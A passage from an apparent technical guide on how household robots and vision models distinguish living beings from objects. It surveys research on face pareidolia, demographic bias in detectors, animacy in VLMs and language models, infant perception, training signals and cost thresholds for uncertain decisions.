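| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Without extra training, the detector missed most of the illusory faces. Training it on animal faces made it detect many more of them. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because they evolved to notice animals as well as other people. They estimate that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That holds for the larger version of the detector, but the figure for the smaller one is under a third.

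The results suggest that training a detector on dogs and cats, so that it misses fewer of them, is also likely to cause more false alarms from sockets.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, showed the same pictures to six models and asked whether each face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. RetinaFace, which they ran for comparison, accepted only about 1% of the illusory faces. But three of the six models labelled about half of the faces "human" even when people had seen them as something else, such as an animal or a cartoon.

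Chen and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the faces at all. They cut each face into 64 tiles and shuffled them, replaced it with a patch of its average colour, or used another part of the same photograph instead. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers for four of the models, on 400 pictures in which people had seen a non-human face.

| Model | Illusory face | Shuffled tiles | Another part of the photograph | Plain colour |
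|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 100 |
| CLIP (larger version) | 43.8 | 86.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" much less often once the face was gone, so it was at least responding to the face. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every patch of plain colour. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of these patches, it mentioned a person every time, in one case "a person standing in a room with a white wall".

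Qwen2-VL also labelled every photograph of a real face "human", so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only pictures of people. SmolVLM had the best combination of results, because it recognised almost every real face and rarely labelled anything else "human".

The wording of the question mattered here too. When it listed only the categories, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the illusory faces human. When it mentioned a possible face-like pattern, this rose to 96%, and the model also labelled every plain patch human. Before using a VLM to check whether a basket contains an animal, it would therefore help to ask the same question about many empty baskets, to see how often the model wrongly reports one.

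These models are small and older than the best ones available in late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a new robot would do. The method is still useful, because a builder can run the same checks on any model in an afternoon.

### People whom models mislabel or miss

A model that works well on average can still fail some groups of people much more often than others. The paper that introduced CLIP reported one of the best-known examples, and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) describe the test in more detail in *Evaluating CLIP*. They gave CLIP 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. For each photograph, CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels. Fourteen were ordinary descriptions, one for each combination of race and gender, and seven were insulting or harmful to apply to a person: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee",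 "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

CLIP gave 4.9% of the people a non-human label. The rate varied greatly by race.

| FairFace category | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% |
| White | 5.5% |
| Latino | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 0.0% |

About 14% of people aged 20 or under received a non-human label, a higher rate than in any other age group. The list of labels had no word for a child, so Agarwal and colleagues added "child" and ran the test again. The proportion labelled either non-human or criminal fell from 29.5% to 14.7% among people aged 10 to 19, but only from 19.1% to 18.6% among people in their fifties.

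Adding a word helped because CLIP has to choose from the descriptions it is given, so if none of them suits a child, a wrong one is more likely to score highest. A robot's builder could make the same mistake by listing "man" and "woman" but not "baby". But the missing word doesn't explain the difference between races, since the list had a description for every racial category. Agarwal and colleagues point out that training data can also introduce social biases, and adding a word to the list doesn't remove those.

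The labels in this test would not all be equally dangerous in a home. A robot that protects both people and animals would still protect someone it had labelled "animal", although the label would be degrading and unacceptable. A person would be in greater physical danger if the robot labelled them "doll" or "mannequin". The test didn't include such labels, so it can't show whether the same groups would be at risk.

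Object detectors can also miss a person entirely, drawing no box around them. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 24 leading pedestrian detectors, and every one missed children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight more recent detectors on thousands of street photographs and also found that they missed children more often.

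Size is probably part of the reason. A toddler 75 cm tall is less than half the height of a 170 cm adult. At the same distance, the toddler takes up only about a fifth of the area in the image, so the detector has much less to work with. This should matter less in a bedroom than on a street, because the robot is closer. But a toddler is also more likely than an adult to be under a table or behind a chair.

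Posture may cause similar trouble. Pedestrian detectors learn mainly from images of people standing or walking. Someone lying on the floor has a different outline, and a low camera may capture little more than the soles of their feet. A wheelchair's frame can hide much of a person's legs. Builders therefore have good reason to test a detector made for streets on people who are sitting, lying down or using a wheelchair before relying on it in a care home.

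An overall miss rate can hide these failures, just as it can hide misses in the rare baskets that contain a cat. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the people in a set of test photographs are children, and that the detector misses 20% of the children but only 2% of the adults. Its overall miss rate would be only 2.9%, but the rate would be much higher for a family with three small children.

### Predicting what a living being will do

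The robot has to recognise a toddler and also anticipate where the toddler will go. People expect living beings to pursue goals and objects to follow the laws of physics. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested whether VLMs make the same distinction, using an adult version of an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward designed for infants.

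In each short video, two objects appeared at the top of the screen. In half the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog came in from the bottom and went to one of the objects. In the other half, a pendulum struck an inanimate actor such as a ball, which rolled to one side and stopped near an object. The screen then went grey, and the objects came back with their places swapped. The viewer had to choose which of two pictures was more likely to come next.

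Treger and Ullman counted an answer as correct if the viewer expected the girl to go to the same object in its new place, or the ball to roll the same way as before. They showed one video to each of 200 people and all 200 videos to each of eight VLMs. Guessing would score about 50 in each condition.

| | Animate: correct out of 100 | Inanimate: correct out of 100 | Difference made by the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
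| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Humans | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the number of times the viewer expected an animate actor to go to the same object, minus the number of times it expected an inanimate one to. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both expected the girl or the dog to go after the object much more often than they expected the ball to. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards the old path whatever the actor, so it seems to have failed with living beings and excelled with objects. GPT-5.2 leaned towards the old object, so its results seem nearly the reverse. The bottom four models made little or no useful distinction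 between animate and inanimate actors.

The difference might come from the pendulum rather than from recognising a living being. The pendulum appeared only in the inanimate videos, so a model could have done well by noticing that something had pushed the ball. It is also uncertain what a girl will do next. A quarter of the people expected her to return to the same place, and they may have had sensible reasons.

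The results are more relevant to planning than to deciding whom to protect. If a robot moves a toddler's favourite toy to the other side of the room, it should predict that the toddler will go after the toy, and keep its arm out of the way. A model that predicts the toddler will go back to the old spot might get this wrong. But the test doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would harm a child more readily than GPT-5.2. A model could predict the girl's path badly and still recognise that she is a girl and that a robot must not hit her. The test also didn't include anyone lying still, such as a sleeping infant.

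All eight models are older than the leading ones in December 2026. Qwen 3.5 Plus already scored higher than the human participants in both conditions, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The section "Training a robot to recognise living beings" covers the rest of Treger and Ullman's work, on teaching networks about animacy before other tasks.

A model can also be more accurate than people and still make different mistakes. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), 34 of 45 models were better than people at naming objects from their silhouettes. Only four of those 34 matched people in which pictures they got wrong as closely as people match each other. The test wasn't specifically about living things, but it suggests that owners can't rely on what they find easy to see to predict where a robot will fail.

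### Animacy inside language models

A VLM answers in words, so its behaviour also depends on how its language model distinguishes living things from objects. Several experiments have studied this with text alone.

*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models. In one task, the models had to choose the more acceptable of two sentences, such as "Beth scares Roger" and "A carriage scares Roger". GPT-4 did about as well as people, while the smaller models did worse.

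The models also rated how surprising each part was, from 0 to 30, in stories where an object behaves like a person. In one, an apple pie chats with a grandmother at the market, tells her a secret recipe and gets angry when she steals it. The models rated the talking pie as surprising at first, but less so as the story went on. In earlier recordings of brain activity, people adapted in a similar way, but only the largest models adapted as fully. The comparison is rough because a model's surprise rating may not reflect how it processes the sentence.

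These results suggest that a description can change whether a language model treats something as animate. The danger for a robot would be a description that makes a living thing seem like an object. If an owner asks it to "put that pile of laundry in the machine", the VLM might give too much weight to the word "laundry" and too little to the picture. Ranaldi and colleagues didn't test this, but a builder could by asking about the same photographs with and without the word.

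More recently, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that distinguish animate from inanimate things. They studied four open models, from the early GPT-2 Small to the newer Qwen 3 4B. They wrote pairs of unfinished sentences that differed by one verb. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing, such as a light. For each sentence, they compared the model's average score for about 400 to 450 animate nouns with its average for a similar number of inanimate ones.

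A model passed a pair only if it ranked animate nouns above inanimate ones after the first sentence and below them after the second. The models passed 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Punzo and colleagues used the pairs each model passed to look for a "circuit", a set of connections inside the model that produces the behaviour.

To test a possible circuit, they ran the model on the second sentence but replaced the signals in the chosen connections with those from the first. If the circuit really carries the information about animacy, the model should now prefer a person. They measured how much of the preference came across:

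$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}$$

*m* is the model's average preference for animate nouns over inanimate ones. A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means the model behaved as if given the first sentence. In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the connections were enough to reach 0.85. The other models needed between 7% and 13%. Randomly chosen sets of the same size had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the circuits matter.

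Builders can't yet rely on monitoring such a circuit to tell when a robot should stop for something living. These circuits carried over only partly to related tasks about animacy, so one that works for unfinished sentences might not work for questions about a photograph.

The animate nouns were also all words for people, such as "officer", "manager" and "farmer". Punzo and colleagues chose them to contrast people who act on purpose with inanimate causes. The circuits therefore have more to do with whether something can act on purpose than with whether it can be harmed. A robot also has to protect cats and newborn babies, which would be poor endings for either sentence.

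## Training a robot to recognise living beings

Whether a vision model groups a toy cat with animals or with objects depends heavily on its training, so a builder has to choose a training signal that will teach the robot the difference. A training signal is anything that shows a learning system whether its output was right or wrong. It is usually a label that a person has attached to a picture, but it can also be a later event or a penalty. Infants begin to tell people from furniture long before anyone can explain the difference, so researchers have looked to infants for signals that don't depend on labels.

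### What infants notice

Babies can't report what they see as alive, so psychologists measure where they look and for how long. Newborns prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that this preference appears within minutes of birth, and also in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face, so it probably doesn't depend on experience.

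According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns favour both faces and other top-heavy patterns, and by three months they favour faces alone. Newborns also look longer at faces with open eyes than at faces with closed eyes, so a sleeping face would trigger the preference less strongly.

Newborns also respond to movement. *I like the way you move* (Lunghi and Di Giorgio, 2024) describes experiments in which two-day-old babies preferred an object that started moving or changed speed with nothing pushing it. Three-day-olds preferred dots that moved like a walking creature to dots that moved at random. But *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that newborns had no preference between a walking figure made of dots and a scrambled version of it, so they probably respond to the separate dots without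 seeing a body.

The preference for biological motion doesn't grow steadily from birth. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* measured the share of looking time that infants gave to an upright walking figure, where 50% would mean no preference. The share was 46.5% at two months, not significantly different from 50%, then 56% at three months and 64% at two years. A reflex present at birth may fade at around two months, as slower-developing parts of the brain take over, or the newborn results may be less reliable than they seem.

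*Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* (Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues, 2007) gives some reason to doubt that newborns recognise living movement. Babies watched dots that either obeyed or broke the two-thirds power law, the link between speed and curvature that iCub's software used to detect human movement. They looked longer at the dots that broke it. The researchers suggested that the unnatural movement surprised the babies. That may be right, but if longer looking can mean either preference or surprise, a difference in either direction would count as evidence that newborns recognise living movement.

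### Hands, boxes and robots

By about six months, infants also seem to treat some movements as having a goal. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward (1998), babies repeatedly watched a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear instead of a ball. After the toys were swapped, babies of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached for the other toy in the old place than when she reached for the same toy in its new place, according to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023). They seem to have seen the bear as the goal of the reach. Babies did not show this pattern when a rod or a mechanical claw reached for the toy.

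A claw looks and moves differently from a hand. In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward (2004) separated these differences by having the person wear a metallic gold glove, which hid the skin but barely changed the hand's shape or movement. The table shows the infants' average looking time in seconds, with 16 infants in each row.

| Age and hand | Old toy in its new place | New toy in the old place |
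|---|---|---|
| 7 months, bare | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 7 months, gloved | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| 12 months, bare | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 12 months, gloved | 6.0 | 6.8 |

With the glove on, neither age group treated the reach as having a goal. In a follow-up, infants first saw that the gloved hand belonged to a person, and those who had watched her attentively did treat the reach as having a goal. A home robot could have the same trouble with a hand in an oven glove, and keeping track of whose hand it is would help there too.

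The glove result suggests that infants rely on the look of a familiar agent. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) found evidence against this in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* Five-month-olds watched a box start moving across a table by itself. When the box took the place of the hand in Woodward's test, the infants treated it as having a goal, although it had no face, skin or limbs.

The way a box moves can also strongly affect what infants expect of it. In a related experiment by Luo and colleagues, five-month-olds were not surprised when a box that had moved by itself changed direction or stayed still after something hit it, but they were surprised when a box that had only moved in someone's hand did the same. But *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, which describes that experiment, also lists several studies in which a single self-started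 movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal. Many of those results came from control conditions, so they have received little attention.

Infants probably use both movement and appearance to recognise living beings. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which 10-month-olds saw that an object covered in fur or feathers was hollow. They looked longer if the object had moved by itself than if a person had moved it in the same way. They seem to have expected a furry or feathered object that moves by itself to have something inside.

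Woodward's result has held up in other experiments, but a related claim about prediction has not. An earlier study had found that when an object was moved, 11-month-olds looked ahead to its new place, expecting the hand to reach for it there. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) repeated the test in several laboratories and found that infants instead expected the hand to follow its old path. So infants may notice afterwards that someone has reached for something new without being able to predict the reach, which a robot must do to keep its arm out of a toddler's way.

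Older infants also take account of how a thing behaves with other people. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues, 2010), 64 infants aged 18 months sat facing a metallic humanoid robot 50 cm tall. Some watched it play with an adult. It touched its head when she asked where its head was, copied her arm movements, and made movements for her to copy. The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two toys. Infants scored a point when they looked at the same toy first and lost one when they looked at the other.

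| What the infants had seen | Followed the robot's gaze at least once | Average score (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult playing together | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moving, adult still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Robot and adult moving out of step | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Adult moving, robot still | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

Only the first group's average score was reliably above zero. Meltzoff and colleagues concluded that the infants had begun to treat the robot as something that could see. But the effect was small: even the first group averaged only about half a point out of four. With 16 infants per group, the gap between 13 and 9 could also easily be chance. In another experiment, with 32 infants aged 17 months, a person's gaze directed attention to an object more strongly than a robot's did, according to *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*.

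If the infants did think the robot was watching, they were wrong about how it worked, because an operator in the next room was triggering its movements. Social responses are a poor training signal because they can make a machine seem to perceive, as this robot may have done, and because a sleeping baby doesn't produce any.

Jean Piaget reported in the 1920s that young children call the sun, the wind or even a bicycle alive because it moves. Children are also slow to accept that plants are alive, and they are less certain about robots, which move like animals but are built like appliances. A vision model that learned mainly from movement would probably also classify bicycles as alive and houseplants as lifeless. Those mistakes would do little harm in a home, but the model would also classify a sleeping cat as lifeless.

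### A crude detector that trains a better one

Newborns' preferences don't distinguish a face from a top-heavy pattern, yet within months infants do much better. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the two processes that the psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed to explain this. The first, Conspec, is an inborn detector in the older parts of the brain, beneath the cortex, that responds to the rough layout of a face. The second, Conlearn, is a system in the cortex that learns what faces look like in detail. Conspec makes the baby turn towards faces, which gives Conlearn many faces to learn from.

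*The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* notes that inborn knowledge of this kind could cover other features, including biological motion. Lunghi and Di Giorgio propose a similar sequence for movement, with a coarse filter, present at birth, that directs attention towards living things and a later system that works out what they are doing.

The account explains why a preference for top-heavy patterns would disappear as infants learn about real faces. It also fits the preference in chicks, which have had no chance to learn. The account is weakest on the brain mechanism, where Lunghi and Di Giorgio acknowledge that the evidence in human newborns is indirect and the explanation remains "almost speculative". Some researchers also doubt that newborns have a detector specifically for faces. Newborns may instead prefer top-heavy patterns in general, including faces.

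A crude detector can help train a robot in two ways. It can choose the training examples, by pointing the camera at whatever may be alive, or it can label those examples as living. Johnson and Morton's detector mainly chooses examples. This is safer, because a wrong choice only wastes some time, whereas a wrong label trains the robot on false information.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory in which a crude detector also supplies answers to learn from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing nothing, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards. This division makes social instincts such as compassion hard to explain. An inborn reaction to a friend's distress has to respond to the thought of a friend in distress, but the brain has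 to learn that thought, and genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will represent it.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes that simple visual detectors in the brainstem train a predictor elsewhere in the brain. When a detector responds to something that looks like a person, for example, the predictor learns which thoughts tend to be active at the time. It can later respond to those thoughts when nobody is in sight. Byrnes adds that the brainstem directs attention and adjusts how fast the predictor learns, so that it comes to respond to the right thing. The proposal draws on existing research about each part, but the way he combines the parts is a hypothesis.

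One objection in the online discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which is also relevant to robots, is that if a spider drops onto an exercise bike in a dark basement, the predictor should learn to associate exercise bikes as well as spiders with danger. Byrnes agreed, but argued that the bike would become only very weak evidence of danger, and that encountering a series of harmless bikes would undo this learning.

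A robot could make the same mistake if a heat sensor supplied the labels for training its vision model. If the cat always sleeps in a blue basket, the model may learn that blue baskets contain cats, and then fail to recognise the cat in a white one. Adding pictures of the empty basket and of the cat in other places would correct both errors.

### Machines that learn from simple events

*From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to recognise hands in unlabelled video. It started with a crude detector for "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image reaches a still part, which then moves or changes. In ordinary video of people handling things, the part that arrives is usually a hand. The program collected these parts as examples, learned from them what hands look like, and could then find hands that weren't moving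 anything.

That last step makes the method attractive for a home robot, because the robot learns from movement but can then recognise something that is lying still. The training signal is rough, since a stick or the robot's own gripper can also arrive and move an object. Mover events also identify only things that act on other things, which a kitten asleep in a jumper does not do.

Treger and Ullman tested whether learning about animacy first helps with a later task. Each scene was a still image made of icons, with two objects and one actor, such as a girl or a suitcase. An animate actor always went to the same object, even after the objects swapped places, while an inanimate actor always went to the same side. One network turned each scene into a short description, such as "cake, bag, girl", and a second used the descriptions to predict whether the actor would go left or right.

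Treger and Ullman trained two versions of the model, only one of which had the type of actor included in the description, as in "animate girl". They ran each experiment 15 times with new random scenes and averaged the results.

| Test | Accuracy with the animate label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, 320 training examples | 100% | About 80% |
| New objects, 1,280 training examples | 100% | 87% |
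| New objects and new actors | 100% | 65% |
| New actors, with the layout turned upside down | Nearly 100% | About 63% |

In the last two tests, the networks also received one earlier example of the actor's behaviour, so the version without the label had enough information to get every answer right, but it still did badly.

In a further experiment, the model did not receive the label. Instead, two extra frames at the start showed whether the actor changed position by itself. One version first learned to classify actors from these frames, which it did perfectly after training on 320 examples. It then used its own label to predict the actor's next move with nearly perfect accuracy. The other version saw the same frames but learned the whole task at once. Its accuracy was about 60% with the smallest training set and 85% with the largest.

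This is good evidence that splitting a task into steps can save a lot of data, but much weaker evidence that a robot needs a concept of animacy. The researchers designed the scenes so that an actor's type completely determined its behaviour. A network given the label therefore only had to learn a two-part rule. As Treger and Ullman point out, "animate" was an arbitrary label to the network. "Red" and "blue" would have worked just as well if red actors had followed objects and blue ones hadn't.

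Real animals don't follow such a rule. A cat may go back to its favourite toy, go to the other one or fall asleep. The label based on self-propulsion would also fail with a sleeping cat, and so would Cog's movement rules. Treger and Ullman leave open whether the benefit would carry over to large models and real scenes.

Labelling a living being correctly doesn't guarantee that a robot will behave correctly around it. The eight VLMs from the prediction test classified the actors as animate or inanimate with 98% accuracy on average, but most were poor at predicting what the animate ones would do. A robot could likewise label a cat correctly and then plan as if the cat would stay where it was, so a builder also has to train and test how the robot uses the label to choose its actions.

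### Comparing the signals

A household robot can learn from some signals that infants lack, though it can't learn as infants do, through months of being carried around by people who correct their mistakes. The table compares six of these signals.

| Signal | What it can teach | Main cost | False lesson it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from people | Any category that people can recognise | Many hours of work | Whatever the labeller overlooked is an object |
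| Matched pairs of living beings and lookalikes | The difference between a cat and a toy cat | Careful staging | Half of all heaps contain an animal |
| Heat or radar reading | What a warm or breathing body looks like to a camera | Extra sensors on the training robots | Fresh laundry is alive; a cool tortoise isn't |
| Later movement | What an animal looks like while it is still | Long recordings from homes | Anything that hasn't moved is an object |
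| Simulated damage | Which movements cause harm | Building the simulation and setting its values | A cat matters as much as a plate |
| Higher cost for misses | To raise the alarm on weaker evidence | More false alarms | The score is a probability |

People can label almost anything, including a tortoise or a person in a wheelchair, but only if they notice it. Someone who sees a photograph of a heap of towels and doesn't know there is a cat underneath will label it "laundry", and the model will learn to make the same mistake with confidence. The person who took the photograph would have known about the cat, so it makes sense to ask owners what their photographs show instead of relying only on strangers. Labelling also takes a lot of time, about 560 hours for 100,000 pictures at 20 seconds each.

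Matched photographs make the training more precise. A builder could photograph the same basket, towel and light with a sleeping cat, with a toy cat and with neither. The background is then the same in each picture, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. Given Duyck and colleagues' results, the builder should include the toys and label them as objects. The photographer has to wait for the cat to settle by itself, because putting a reluctant cat under a towel would be unkind and would spoil the pictures.

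Some pairs will look identical because the towel hides everything, but they are worth keeping because they can teach the model to give an uncertain score when a picture doesn't show whether an animal is present. The usual training penalty is lowest when the model's score for a picture equals the share of similar-looking training pictures that contain an animal. If half of the covered baskets in the collection held a cat, the model should learn to score a covered basket at about 0.5. But far fewer than half of real baskets hold a cat, so the builder has to correct the score before treating it as the chance that a basket at home holds a cat.

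### Letting one sensor or a later moment supply the label

A thermal camera or a breathing radar can automatically label pictures for training a vision model. Whenever the sensor detects a warm or breathing body, the robot saves the ordinary camera's picture of the same spot with the label "living". After enough examples, the model may recognise a curled-up cat from an ear or a bit of tail, even on a cheaper robot with neither sensor. This is close to Byrnes's version of the crude detector, in which the signal from a simple detector trains a more flexible one.

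The sensor's mistakes do more harm when they follow a visible pattern. If the thermal camera wrongly labels one heap in twenty as living, at random, the model can't connect the errors with anything in the pictures, and they mostly make its scores less clear-cut. If the wrong labels nearly all fall on fluffy towels fresh from the dryer, the model can learn that fluffy towels are alive. The camera also labels a tortoise at room temperature "object" every time, so the model learns to treat tortoises as objects, however much data it has.

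Builders can limit the second problem by using only the positive readings as labels. They would label a warm, breathing heap as living and a cool, still one as unknown until somebody has looked inside. The robot would then have too few confirmed examples of empty baskets, but it can collect more by gently unpacking baskets and recording what was there.

Training a vision model from a thermal camera also causes a problem if the finished robot uses both. The model will tend to repeat the camera's mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the model had been trained independently. If neither detects a tortoise, the robot has little more evidence that none is there than it would have from one of them.

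Later movement is the best signal for labelling sleeping animals. If a robot records a grey heap on the sofa, and twenty minutes later the heap stands up and walks away, the robot can label the earlier pictures "cat". This gives it examples of still animals that a motion detector would miss. Infants in Luo and Baillargeon's study similarly kept treating the box as an agent after they had seen it move by itself.

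To label a heap as living or not, the robot has to follow it through the whole recording and work out what moved. If a cat crawls out from under a towel, the towel moves too, and a program that labels everything that moves as living would get the towel wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner also leaves its charging station by itself, so the robot needs a list of household machines or a second signal such as breathing. The recordings would show people asleep in their own homes, which is a good reason to use volunteers or process the pictures on the robot.

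The most dangerous false lesson the robot could learn is that a heap that never moves is an object. An unconscious person may lie still for hours, and a hibernating tortoise for months. If the program labelled everything that stayed still for ten minutes as an object, the robot would learn to ignore people who urgently need help. As with heat, a lack of movement should leave the label unknown. The robot also shouldn't prod a heap to find out what it is, since the point of learning is to avoid disturbing whatever is there.

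### Simulated damage

None of these signals teaches the robot what would hurt an animal once it has recognised one, and a builder obviously can't let it find out on real animals. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a simulator that supplies a damage signal instead. Every object in a simulated home, and the robot itself, has a health score that starts at 100. Excessive force, extreme temperatures and spilled liquid reduce it. For force, the software calculates a load from everything touching the object:

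$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp}$$

$F_{\parallel}$ is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as when something knocks it, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, as when something squeezes it. The values α and β set how sensitive the object is to each. The damage at each moment is then

$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

A load below the threshold $\mathcal{E}$ does no damage, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above it. An egg would have a low threshold and a high Λ.

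Training a robot only to complete a task doesn't teach it to be careful. Nvidia's vision-language-action model GR00T opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but opened it without damage in only 4%. Balaji and colleagues used the damage signal to improve on this in two ways. First, they filtered the demonstrations, in which people steered a simulated robot through each task, and discarded any where an object's health fell below 95. A robot trained on unfiltered demonstrations to wipe a countertop always finished the job, but avoided damage only 35% of the time.

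The second was to subtract the damage from the reward the robot got for doing the task:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{force}} + d_{\text{heat}} + d_{\text{liquid}})$$

Here *w* is the weight given to damage. With this penalty, safe completion rose from 20% to 100% when the robot moved a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% when it put a cereal box on a crowded shelf.

Training on the filtered demonstrations also made a real robot arm safer. Over 20 trials of shelving a box and pouring water, it behaved unsafely 15% of the time, compared with 75% for an arm whose training ignored damage. Both arms completed about the same number of tasks. The experiment was small, but it shows that robots can learn gentler handling from simulated damage.

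Balaji and colleagues' experiments don't show that robots can learn to recognise anything, because the arm received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them with a camera. The experiments covered damage to objects and to the robot, but not injuries to people or animals. A builder who added a cat would have to set its thresholds by hand, as Balaji and colleagues did for objects, and would need advice from vets to choose them sensibly. Thresholds for force, temperature and liquid would still not account for fear, or for the fact that a cat can suffocate in a closed container without anything pressing on it.

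Another problem is that every object's health runs on the same scale, from 100 down to 0, so with a single value of *w*, the penalty for killing a cat would be no larger than for smashing a plate. The builder could give the cat a much larger weight, but a large enough reward for finishing the laundry could still outweigh it. A rule that forbids the harmful movement outright avoids this trade-off (see "Deciding what to do when the robot is unsure"). Even with a well-chosen penalty, the learned behaviour stays tied to the hazards that training covered, as Tsai and colleagues point out. For example, a robot that has practised only with simulated cats may still squeeze a rabbit.

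### Making misses cost more in training

A builder can also change how much each mistake counts while the vision model is learning. The usual penalty treats a miss and a false alarm alike. Suppose the builder multiplies the penalty for misses by *c*. If a share *q* of the pictures that look a certain way contain an animal, the score that keeps the total penalty lowest is no longer *q* but

$$p = \frac{cq}{cq + (1 - q)}$$

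For example, if one heap in a hundred hides an animal and a miss is penalised 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best score for each heap is about 0.50 instead of 0.01. A robot that stops at scores of 0.5 or more would then stop for all such heaps.

The change takes one line of code. It can also make a small model use more of its capacity to detect animals and less to tell a sock from a shirt. But it adds no information, so if a towel completely hides the cat, the model will only learn to give every towel a higher score. The new score also overstates the risk, so 0.50 means a chance far below 50%. The builder can recover the real share with $q = p/(p + c(1-p))$, or leave the training penalty unchanged and account for the harm of a miss when the robot decides what to do.

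No single signal is good enough, but some can correct each other's mistakes. Heat would identify a still cat as living, and tracking movement over time would rule out warm towels. But none of the automatic signals would label a tortoise asleep in blankets as living. Someone who knows where it is has to supply that label, so builders should save much of their human-labelling budget for the animals and people that the automatic signals miss.

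## Deciding what to do when the robot is unsure

Even a well-trained vision model often can't reliably detect whether a being is inside a covered basket, but the robot still has to decide whether to empty it. The right choice depends on how likely a being is to be inside and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When to go ahead

Let *p* be the probability that the basket holds a being, *H* the cost of harming that being and *S* the cost of stopping for nothing. If the robot goes ahead, the expected cost is *pH*, because harm can follow only if a being is there. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*S*, because the stop is needless only if the basket is empty. Going ahead is better when

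$$pH < (1-p)S, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{S}{S+H}$$

If harming a being were only as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should go ahead whenever the chance that a being is present is below 50%. If harming a cat is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should go ahead only when the chance that a cat is present is below about 1 in 10,000.

The builder has to choose that ratio. If a needless stop wastes a minute of the owner's time, a ratio of 10,000 makes a dead cat as bad as 10,000 lost minutes, or about a week. Many owners would choose a much higher ratio.

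### The laundry basket

Suppose one basket in 500 contains a hidden cat. The robot's camera misses 10% of hidden cats and clears 95% of empty baskets. Its heat sensor misses 5% of hidden cats and clears 98% of empty baskets. These figures are invented. The table shows the results of putting a million baskets through both checks.

| Baskets remaining | With a cat | Without a cat | Chance of a cat |
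|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Camera finds no cat | 200 | 948,100 | About 1 in 4,700 |
| Heat sensor finds no cat either | 10 | 929,138 | About 1 in 93,000 |

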